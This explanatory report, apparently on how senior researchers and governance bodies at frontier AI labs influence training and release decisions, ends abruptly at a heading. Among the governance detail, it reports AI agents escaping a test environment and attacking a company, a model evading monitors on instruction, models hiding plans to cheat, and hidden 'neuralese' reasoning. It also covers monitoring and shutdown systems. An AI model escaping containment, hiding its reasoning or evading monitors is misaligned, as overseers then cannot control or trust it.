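# How senior researchers influence training and release decisions at frontier AI labs

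## Who decides what a frontier AI lab trains and releases

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, mainly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. For each new model, a lab must decide which research to fund, whether to start and continue training, whether its own staff may use the model, and whether to release it to the public. Executives hold most of the formal authority over these decisions, but they rely on researchers for nearly everything they know about what a model can do and how it behaves. Senior researchers have used that position to argue for delays, extra safeguards or different research, and some have resigned when they lost the argument. It is hard to establish how often they change the outcome, since most of these arguments take place in private.

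### The roles

The chief executive runs the company and normally makes the final decision on a release. The board of directors oversees the chief executive and can usually replace them. A chief scientist sets the lab's research direction, and some labs also have a chief research officer, who manages the research staff and their projects. A head of alignment directs work on making models pursue the goals their developers intend, while a head of safety is responsible for safeguards and for testing models for dangerous abilities.

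In late November 2026, Sam Altman was OpenAI's chief executive and Jakub Pachocki its chief scientist, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, was leaving that summer during a wider leadership shake-up. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* reported that Saachi Jain would replace him as interim head of safety systems, and that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese in the new post of vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the aim was to give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches.

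There are conflicting accounts of that reorganisation. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Even if Chen's account is right, the change could either increase or reduce safety staff's influence. Safety staff who sit with the model builders hear about plans sooner, but they also report to an executive who is responsible for research progress.

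Senior research titles mean different things at different companies. Evan Hubinger led alignment science at Anthropic in September 2026, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. In October 2024 Anthropic also made Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who carries out its safety policy, so he both led the science and administered the limits on it. In July 2025 Meta named Shengjia Zhao chief scientist of its Superintelligence Labs, which Alexandr Wang led as chief AI officer. Demis Hassabis was a researcher before he led Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 and ran it himself. A chief scientist under a chief executive who is also a scientist may have less influence than the title suggests.

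### Five decisions about one model

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows how authority over a model shifts as it moves towards public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages, which are research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next. The research stage involves three separate decisions, and different people influence each one. OpenAI tightened its process after July 2026, when Astra was already in development, so the November rules do not fully reflect how it handled Astra earlier in the year.

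The first decisions concern research direction and compute, meaning the chips and chip time that training uses. Astra belongs to a family of reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer. Pachocki recalled in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that OpenAI's confidence in this approach dates from mid-2023, when the RLSlow project produced the first results suggesting that such training would scale. Ideas of this kind normally start with researchers and team leads. The chief scientist judges which ones deserve a larger trial, and the top executives divide the compute.

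Projects within a lab compete for compute. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kantrowitz in the interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the company's top two priorities were a personal assistant and a system that solves hard problems for its user, and that it did not have enough compute even for those two. It had already dropped video generation. Brockman spoke throughout of what "we" had chosen, so the interview doesn't show how much the chief scientist's opinion counted relative to revenue.

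In pretraining, the main training run, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of text. Research leads normally propose the design, data and size of the run. The chief scientist advises on whether the result will justify the expense, and the chief executive or a delegate commits the money. Pachocki uses perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token on average, where lower is better. International Business Times reported that in November he published years of OpenAI's internal tracking data on pretraining and proposed that all developers agree not to cross certain limits in perplexity and other measurements until their ability to monitor AI had reached a set milestone. Altman endorsed the idea. The proposal did not define the milestone or specify who would verify it.

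Safety staff are in their weakest position before training, because they cannot test a model that does not exist yet. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the safeguards each level of capability requires, calls for security controls during the development of models with "High" capabilities. It requires safeguards against severe harm during development only for models that reach, or are forecast to reach, the "Critical" level. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decisions. OpenAI's later public statements are vaguer about who makes decisions about training runs. In a post on automating its research, which Kahn (2026) covered in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, the company said only that "people" decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems.

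In reinforcement learning (RL), the next stage, a model attempts tasks and the training process adjusts it according to a score. Research teams propose the tasks and the length of the run. Safety and security staff can examine the model's behaviour at this stage, and since the summer of 2026 they have also had some power to stop work. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. OpenAI then extended its monitoring. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have critical cybersecurity capabilities, and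 the rule then covered all of Astra's work with tools. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

The 30-minute rule covers individual alarms, but when the decision is whether a whole run goes ahead, safety staff advise the people above them. Glaese said in August that OpenAI had to bring its training runs up to the new requirements, and that however long this took, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. She did not say in that statement who had imposed the condition. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, an OpenAI post from late September, went further and argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier RL run continues. The company was still working on a framework to codify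 the practice, and it called full safety cases (structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use) an aspiration.

Internal deployment begins when the lab's own employees use the model for practical work. Research and engineering teams usually want it early. Kahn reported that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. A delay at this stage therefore also slows the development of the next model. Safety reviewers advise on whether the protections suit the access that staff want to give the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, permits continued development and internal use if the remaining risk is acceptable. The company makes that judgement using recommendations from its Safety Advisory Group, a staff body that reviews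 evidence on dangerous capabilities and safeguards. The group's involvement looks less certain for internal deployment than for launch, because OpenAI wrote in November that the company's determinations "may" go to the group for review.

Lines of authority are clearest for public releases. At OpenAI, product and research managers propose a launch, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a designated person decides, and the board can reverse the decision. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The finding changed the terms of the launch but did not prevent it, and OpenAI released the model two days later with stronger safeguards. The company held back the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it needed more time to meet its safety standards. People outside the lab can also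 influence releases. Engadget reported that OpenAI released an earlier model, GPT-5.6, after the US government had approved it.

### Decision rights, voice and exit

A decision right is the recognised authority to approve, block or stop something. Altman has a decision right over releases, and the staff who can halt an RL run after an unresolved alarm have a narrow one. The Safety Advisory Group gives advice, which leadership can reject. Most researchers have no formal role in the process.

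The most useful vocabulary for people in that position comes from the economist Albert Hirschman. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), he asked what customers and members do when a firm, an association or a state gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Complaints carry more weight when the person complaining could plausibly leave. But if leaving is too easy, those who care most about quality go first, and the organisation loses the critics it most needed. In Hirschman's account, loyalty keeps these people from leaving for a while, which gives voice time to work.

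Hirschman also saw a risk in staying. He wrote about American officials who doubted the Vietnam War but did not resign, and described how a government can tame a dissenter by giving him a recognised role. Colleagues hear him out, feel that they have considered the other side, and discount his view because they knew it in advance. A safety lead who objects to every launch could be discounted in the same way.

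In September 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving, and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, publicly backed him the same week. Axios reported that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. These were unusually blunt statements for a serving research leader. Axios reported no change to Anthropic's training or release plans as a result.

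### Influence without a veto

Expertise is the most obvious reason an executive might listen to a researcher who cannot block anything. A lab can overrule its monitoring specialists, but it cannot easily produce their evidence without them. Their position may be getting stronger. Labs have relied heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the text in which it writes out intermediate reasoning, and Pachocki warned in September that this method was becoming less reliable. In the passage Kahn quoted, he expected "general AI progress to increasingly be bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". If he is right, the few people who can supply that confidence control something the lab needs before it can proceed. They can also take their skills to a rival, so losing them would hurt a lab more than losing Hirschman's dissatisfied customer would hurt a firm.

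Researchers also learn about new results first. Pachocki wrote that he and a colleague spent the night of the RLSlow results at the office, trying to absorb the idea that they would see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, more than a year later, in September 2024. For much of that time, a small group knew about results that customers, regulators and most competitors did not. A company can act on an objection most easily at this stage, before it has bought the chips or promised a product, so researchers who know early have the best chance to change its course. Outsiders are also least likely to hear about an objection at this stage.

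Colleagues' loyalty gives a senior researcher influence because a lab can replace one scientist more easily than a team. If a respected research lead threatens to leave, the chief executive has to estimate how many others would follow, and public support from someone as senior as Hubinger raises that estimate. Loyalty to the company reduces this influence, because people who believe their lab is more careful than its competitors have a reason to stay and accept decisions they dislike.

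### Testing a claim of influence

A lab may delay a model shortly after a researcher warns about it, but the warning may not have influenced the decision. Four questions help separate influence from coincidence.

1. Did the person object before the decision? Public statements often come later, as explanation or protest. Dated memos and contemporaneous reporting are better evidence than recollection.
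2. Did the decision change? A new committee or a sympathetic reply does not count unless the lab then trained, paused or released something differently.
3. Did the change cost the company something, such as money, time or a launch it had planned? A lab gives up little when it agrees to what it already wanted to do.
4. Is there another sufficient explanation? A security breach, a regulator's demand, a shortage of chips or a disappointing model can each delay a release without any help from dissenters.

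In an essay published on 6 September, Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common, but OpenAI had already announced a two-week pause in some of its RL training by 19 August. The pause was a real and expensive change, since the company reported significant costs and delays to frontier research from its new security standards, according to Help Net Security. The essay came too late to have caused the pause, and the attack on Hugging Face, together with the early evidence about Astra, would be enough to explain it. Pachocki may well have pressed for the pause in private. As chief scientist, he may even have helped to make the decision, in which case he was exercising authority rather than dissenting. The public dates don't show whether he did either.

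When a researcher persuades a manager to drop an experiment or postpone a launch, the lab usually has nothing to announce, and confidentiality rules discourage the researcher from mentioning it. Failed attempts may become public through a resignation letter, a leak or a petition. Public evidence therefore overrepresents failures, and counting known cases would make researchers look less influential than they are. It would be equally wrong to assume that a researcher was behind every delay.

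Companies' own accounts are biased in the other direction, because a lab gains from appearing cautious. Axios reported that Alex Bores, a New York Assemblymember, complained in September that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory third-party audits. OpenAI's chief scientist had endorsed mandatory safety rules with outside auditors that same week. A halted training run or a cancelled launch is better evidence of restraint than either man's statement, but evidence of who asked for it is still needed.

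## Formal powers of safety officers, advisory groups and boards

In their safety frameworks, frontier labs describe who reviews a potentially dangerous model and who makes the final decision. Executives usually decide, and safety staff mostly advise. The written procedures still determine what evidence an executive receives before a launch, who else sees it, and whether anyone can stop work during a dispute.

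### What OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group sees

OpenAI applied the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework to Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was already rewriting the framework by mid-August 2026.

Under the framework, OpenAI tracks capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It looks for abilities that could lead to severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It counts as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

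Before a launch, staff run automated tests and compare the results with scores they chose in advance as warning signs. They use the model's strongest settings and a version that rarely refuses requests, because a model that refuses to help with an attack may still be capable of helping. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies or tests by outside experts.

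If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also receives a Safeguards Report, in which staff list the ways the launch could lead to severe harm, the protection against each one, the evidence that the protections work and the risk that remains. The group then recommends deployment, requests more testing, or finds the safeguards inadequate and proposes changes. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which puts some pressure on the group to suggest a fix before a delay.

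The group also makes a few decisions itself. It approves the threat models, which are the company's accounts of how a capability could cause severe harm, and decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. Whether a model is covered can matter as much as the review. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, and a spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model.

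### Who can overrule the group

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decisions, and can accept any remaining risk or act without the advisory group. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster", meaning its members cannot block a launch by withholding a recommendation.

OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes the final decision within the group. OpenAI argues that short terms bring in fresh perspectives while reappointments preserve experience. Short terms also allow an executive to replace a persistent critic without dismissing anyone. In 2025 the chair was Sandhini Agarwal, who had spent five years at the company, according to Obsolete, a newsletter about AI. OpenAI had recently put all its safety governance under the group. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela had moved from head of preparedness to intern on a healthcare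 team, although a spokesperson said he would probably stay involved in preparedness.

OpenAI promises to document its reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation on capability levels, except where the information is highly sensitive, so a researcher who thinks leadership has ignored a warning can check part of the evidence before complaining.

The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the chief executive. In 2024 OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, retired general Paul Nakasone and former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman. According to Peters, in *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*, leadership briefs the committee on safety evaluations before major releases, and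 the committee can delay a launch over safety concerns. Under the Preparedness Framework, the committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. That wording is broad enough to cover development as well as release.

The committee depends on executives for most of its information, and outsiders cannot tell how it uses its power. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that he could not say whether it had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. Its legal position may have improved since OpenAI restructured as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions in return for allowing the change. The group considers the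 most important to be a requirement that directors consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide on safety and security, which means they do not have to weigh shareholders' losses when deciding whether to block a profitable launch on safety grounds.

Under the strictest rule in its framework, OpenAI had promised to halt development of any model with Critical capabilities until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. It had expected to update the framework before it had such a model. But by 18 August it was treating Astra as possibly Critical and continuing some of the model's training and testing under the company's tightest security, while many other Astra jobs stayed paused. On 1 September, in a single post, OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical, described the safeguards such a model needed and judged Astra's own safeguards sufficient for release. The company may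 have settled on its standard internally some weeks earlier, but outsiders had no chance to examine it before OpenAI applied it to a model it wanted to launch.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act adds an outside check by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with civil penalties for breaches. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who approves a deployment. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the company's internal culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. A court has yet to test the state's allegations.

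OpenAI has also given four outside organisations access to its internal models and systems. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest RL run, and Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. These evaluators can find problems and publish reports, but OpenAI still makes the decisions.

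### Stopping a model during training

The review before a launch gives safety staff no way to interrupt a model that is misbehaving in training. OpenAI addressed this after the Hugging Face attack with the rule that lets staff halt work after an unresolved alarm. The procedure, which the company set out in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), has several steps:

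1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events.
2. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system picking up the activity.
3. A likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers a top-priority alert to the safety, security and research teams, whom OpenAI expects to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

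Even when everyone meets the targets, an hour can pass between the first suspicious signal and a pause. The monitoring covers all of Astra's work with tools. It also covers RL training and evaluations with tools for any other model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor.

After a top-priority alert, the rule requires the people who want to continue to show that nothing is wrong, and uncertainty counts against them, whereas before a launch safety staff usually have to persuade an executive that a risk is serious. However, the research team takes part in that judgement, and OpenAI only "expects" a pause rather than making it automatic. In its August announcement, the company did not explain what happens if the teams disagree or who may restart the work.

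OpenAI has reported some evidence that the monitoring is fast enough. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack through the new system, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI ran that test itself on an attack it had already studied, so a real incident in September is better evidence. A model reached the live internet during training because of a configuration error. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

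In November, OpenAI made it technically easier to act on a decision to stop a model. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of that decision. Raj (2026) explained in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job gets an identification number, and the servers running the model keep checking whether that job still has permission. If Control Room fails, the servers refuse all requests. Because the servers do the checking, a stop does not depend on the research team's code.

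Control Room also requires researchers to link any job that involves AI agents to an approved safety case before the job can start. Whoever approves the safety cases therefore has considerable power over research. Their standards may not yet be very demanding, because OpenAI had described full safety cases as an aspiration only six weeks earlier.

With Astra, OpenAI introduced another gate, a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" (*Safety overview*, 2026). Alignment staff can now raise a problem before thousands of colleagues depend on the model, when a delay is less disruptive. The overview does not name who sets the pass mark or who can waive it. It reports that Astra respected safety limits better than Sol did but was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought. In some tests, the model successfully evaded monitoring when researchers instructed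 it to. A good result on an alignment evaluation is less reassuring if the model can hide its reasoning from the evaluators.

### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

Anthropic relies on a single executive, whereas OpenAI has a committee. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in May 2025, made the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for approving training and deployment decisions, checking major contracts against the policy and interpreting unclear rules. Staff prepared reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, and Anthropic sought comments from internal and external experts. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan, then made the decision together.

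If the officer and the chief executive must both agree, the officer has something close to a veto, although in practice the officer works for the chief executive. Kaplan was also chief science officer, which gave him technical knowledge and standing among researchers but meant he might have to delay his own projects.

Before deploying a model, the two executives had to send their decision and the evidence to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but they did not need the trustees' consent. Anthropic created the trust to protect its public mission, and the trustees have no financial stake in the company. Their main power is to choose directors, eventually a majority of the board, and the board can replace the chief executive. This gives them long-term influence over who runs Anthropic, but it is a slow way to stop an imminent launch. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change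 the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement.

Anthropic employees could report breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously. Complaints about the officer could go to board members instead. The company promised to protect people who made reports, and the officer had to tell the board promptly about breaches that created a material risk. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed several shortcomings, including finishing a set of evaluations three days late. The disclosure shows that the company was willing to admit small failures, but it is weak evidence of how the process would handle a complaint that threatened a major release.

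In May 2025, Anthropic applied its stronger "ASL-3" protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a dangerous threshold for weapons-related abilities. Its policy was designed to add safeguards in such uncertain cases. But eight days before the launch, Anthropic had narrowed what the ASL-3 security standard required against threats from insiders. Amodei and Kaplan could propose such changes, and the board approved them after consulting the trust. How firmly such a policy constrains releases therefore depends on the procedure for changing it. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy around regular Risk Reports and, as Time magazine reported, dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards.

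### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind has two safety councils. Its Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research, projects and partnerships against Google's AI principles. In 2025 chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim co-chaired it with Helen King, who led the company's responsibility work. The AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder and chief AGI scientist Shane Legg, deals with risks from highly capable future systems.

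In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind defined "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. If evaluators find signs that a model is approaching one, the company prepares a response plan, which a corporate governance body must approve. Such a body must also find the safety case adequate before a general release. In September 2025 the company extended the reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI research abilities.

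Formally, a council that rejects a safety case can stop a release, which would be more power than OpenAI's advisory group has. But Google named the two DeepMind councils and a company-wide compliance council only as examples of suitable bodies, so it is unclear which of them must approve a given model. It is also unclear whether Demis Hassabis or Google's chief executive could override a refusal. Legg's role gives a senior scientist a formal place in the process, but the public documents don't show how often he has used it to delay anything.

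Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, sets limits on models that could enable catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attacks. Meta said it would not release a model at its "high" risk level until it had reduced the risk, and would stop developing a model at the "critical" level if it could not reduce the risk. Internal and outside experts contribute to the assessment, and senior decision-makers make the final decision. Meta did not give its chief scientist or its safety staff a separate veto.

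xAI put more emphasis on measurable limits. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, it set numerical targets, such as a maximum rate at which a model may lie on a particular test, and planned to make named employees responsible for individual risks. The framework is much less specific about who approves a launch. xAI had released Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August, so outsiders could not examine the safety results until people were already using the model.

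| Lab | Who advises | Who decides | Who can veto or reverse | What the lab publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025 framework and 2026 training rules) | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designee | The board can reverse a decision; safety, security and research teams can pause work after an alert | System cards, test results and reasons for major deployments |
| Anthropic (May 2025 policy) | Internal and external experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Either executive in effect; the board through its authority over the chief executive | System cards, policy changes and, since 2026, Risk Reports |
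| Google DeepMind (2025 framework) | Evaluation teams and review councils | A governance body for safety cases; final executive authority is unclear | A council can reject a safety case on paper | Model cards and, for some models, framework reports |
| Meta (February 2025 framework) | Internal and external experts | Senior decision-makers | No separate veto | Framework and selected test results |
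| xAI (August 2025 framework) | Employees responsible for individual risks | No named decision-maker | No named veto holder | Framework and model cards |

### The disputes over the Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft's joint Deployment Safety Board, which predated all of these frameworks, formally reviewed powerful models before either company released them. People who worked at OpenAI or sat on its board have described several occasions when the companies bypassed this review or Altman misreported its results.

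The earliest dispute concerns a test in India in late 2022. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Kevin Roose of the New York Times that Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing there (*OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance*, 2024). Some OpenAI employees believed that it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo said he had heard that Microsoft did not get the joint board's approval first. Microsoft initially denied that the test had used any OpenAI model, but later acknowledged that it had included an early version of GPT-4, which the joint board had not reviewed beforehand.

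OpenAI's directors, who sat on a separate body, learned of the breach by chance. According to Keach Hagey's Wall Street Journal article *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI* (2025), an employee stopped an independent director in the hallway after a board meeting and asked whether the directors knew about it, and they did not. Microsoft had run the test, but OpenAI's executives were responsible for keeping their directors informed.

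Hagey also reported a dispute about features for GPT-4. Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three of them. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documents and found approval for only one.

A dispute followed in 2023 over whether GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper successor to GPT-4, needed a review at all. In Hagey's account, Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that OpenAI's legal department had said the model did not need to go before the joint board. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who said he had not told Altman that.

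Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, and that this made it almost impossible for them to judge how well those processes worked. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, responded that a review by the law firm WilmerHale had found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development did not lead the directors to remove Altman in November 2023.

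Taylor's answer is about why the directors acted and does not settle what Altman told Murati. Altman may have misunderstood a conversation with a lawyer, or believed that an update to a reviewed model needed no second review. Microsoft's admission makes the India case the best established of the three. The accounts of the GPT-4 features and GPT-4 Turbo rely more on former insiders, though both describe colleagues checking claims against documents or with the lawyer concerned.

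If these accounts are right, the joint board could be bypassed without anyone having to win an argument against it. A company can start a "test" before it asks for approval, or an executive can decide that a model falls outside the rules. Directors who receive only a summary may never learn of either. Toner and Murati each discovered a discrepancy because they checked a claim at its source.

### The case for and against a researchers' veto

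Some of these weaknesses would matter less if safety researchers could block a launch themselves. Supporters of a binding veto argue that the people who understand the evidence best should not have to persuade an executive whose company loses money with every delay. Without a veto, advisers can be overruled even when they are right, as happened before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's rocket boosters, recommended against flying in such cold weather. Their managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died.

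American rules on medical research offer a precedent for giving safety staff a veto. An ethics board reviews federally funded experiments on people, and university officials cannot overrule its rejection of a study, though they can reject one it has approved. A lab could adopt the same arrangement for its most dangerous models. The chief executive could still cancel a launch that safety staff had cleared, but could not go ahead without their approval.

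The main objection to giving researchers a veto is that they are less accountable than directors and chief executives, who answer to shareholders, regulators and courts for what the company does. A researcher who blocks a model may seriously hurt customers and colleagues without having to answer for it in the same way. A veto could also make the chief executive feel less responsible, because if a model caused harm, the chief executive could point out that the safety officer had approved it.

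Safety researchers' expertise also covers only part of what the decision requires. A specialist in monitoring can judge whether a model might deceive its overseers, but may know little about how much hospitals or security teams would gain from it. OpenAI faced a trade-off between risk and benefit with Astra, whose dangerous cyber abilities also help defenders find flaws in their own systems. A veto holder is likely to lean towards caution, since people will blame them for a disaster they allowed but rarely notice the benefits they prevented.

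Giving researchers a veto would not guarantee caution or independence, because they have interests of their own. They could use the veto to get more staff or computing power, or to slow a project that competes with theirs. Financial interests may instead discourage them from using it, because many lab employees own shares and lose money if a delay lets a rival get ahead.

These objections apply most strongly to a permanent veto over any release, and less to a temporary veto limited to specific factual questions, such as whether a model has crossed a threshold or whether a safeguard passed its test. The board could overrule the researchers, but only after reading their evidence and giving its reasons in writing. The directors would remain accountable, and the chief executive could no longer dismiss a warning on their own. OpenAI's 30-minute rule already works somewhat like this, since it lets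 staff stop an activity on limited evidence while leaving the larger decision to others.

The holder of such a veto would also need protection from the people it restrains. If the chief executive can replace the holder every year, as OpenAI's can with members of the Safety Advisory Group, the holder may be replaced after one firm refusal. The board would therefore have to control the appointment. The holder would also need to know about every model before anyone used it, because the Deployment Safety Board could not stop a test that nobody had told it about. A system like Control Room could help if the servers could not run a model without the veto holder's approval.

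## Choosing research directions, model designs and compute

Senior researchers often have their greatest influence before any safety review begins, because their choices determine which models will exist and how easily reviewers will be able to understand them. Even a binding veto over releases would apply only to models that a lab had already decided to build. By the time safety staff receive a model, researchers have settled its architecture (how its parts fit together and how information moves through them), its training method and the abilities they most wanted to improve. Reviewers can ask for more tests or stronger safeguards, but a different architecture would mean training the model again, and few executives would agree to that after paying for the original run.

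Senior researchers also influence what a lab decides not to pursue, and no launch review covers those decisions. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI could make its models better at research mathematics with more effort, but that he and his colleagues felt more urgency about automating AI research and alignment research. He traced the company's wider strategy to about 2017, when several projects kept improving as they received more compute. OpenAI then sought far more compute than it had planned and concentrated on a few research directions that could use it.

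### Why OpenAI left the chain of thought alone

After the RLSlow results of 2023, OpenAI's researchers had to decide whether to score a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons, as well as its final answer during RL. A lab could, for example, penalise reasoning that is long-winded, offensive or openly dishonest. According to Pachocki, OpenAI adopted a rule against this and scored only the final answer.

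The rule exists because penalizing bad thoughts may teach a model to hide them. If training penalizes a model for writing that it plans to cheat on a coding test, the model can avoid the penalty by not cheating, or by cheating without mentioning it. A model whose training ignores the chain of thought has no direct incentive to disguise anything there, so people or software reading the text are more likely to catch a plan to cheat. Researchers use the term "monitorability" for how well humans or other systems can detect a model's intentions from its reasoning and actions.

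When OpenAI released its first reasoning model as o1-preview, it hid the raw chain of thought from users. Pachocki says the company did this to avoid pressure to supervise the chain of thought. Customers who could read it might have complained about rude or alarming passages, and OpenAI would have been tempted to train the model not to produce them. He says a secondary reason was to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's outputs.

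OpenAI's announcement at the time supports much of this account. The company said it was hiding the chain of thought partly so that it could monitor it, so Pachocki did not invent the safety argument afterwards. But it also cited competitive advantage, so the decision is weak evidence that OpenAI would have hidden the reasoning for safety alone. The rule against supervising the reasoning is better evidence that safety mattered, since it deprived OpenAI of a direct way to make that reasoning shorter and cheaper. Pachocki says only that the company has "strived" to keep the rule, and a lab can break it by accident. Anthropic has disclosed in a risk report that it unintentionally applied training pressure to its models' reasoning.

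By September 2026 Pachocki thought the rule protected less than it used to. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AIs, and the lab has to supervise many of those messages. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and improved pretraining lets them solve harder problems without writing anything down. These are all side effects of making models more capable, and Pachocki is responsible for both that progress and the monitoring it weakens.

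### How recurrent depth hides reasoning

Most language models are Transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers in order and produce another token at the top. A reasoning model writes many of these tokens to a scratchpad, called its chain of thought, and feeds them back in at the bottom of the stack to work out the next step.

Models with recurrent depth, also called looped Transformers, run one block of layers several times before producing the next token. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, explained that the block's output goes straight back into the block without appearing on the scratchpad. The model does more work between written words, in numbers that people cannot read. Researchers sometimes call this hidden reasoning "neuralese".

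How much reasoning is hidden depends on how often the loop runs. Suppose a hypothetical model has 100 layers and runs a block of 20 of them five times, so each token goes through 180 layers' worth of calculation. If the block runs 100 times instead, the figure rises to 2,080. The model could then do far more of its reasoning out of sight, even though it has the same layers.

Labs have strong commercial reasons to use the technique. A looped model gets more from the same layers by reusing them, and Kahn cited studies in which such models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Reasoning that a model doesn't write out is also harder for competitors to copy.

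### The 2025 warning

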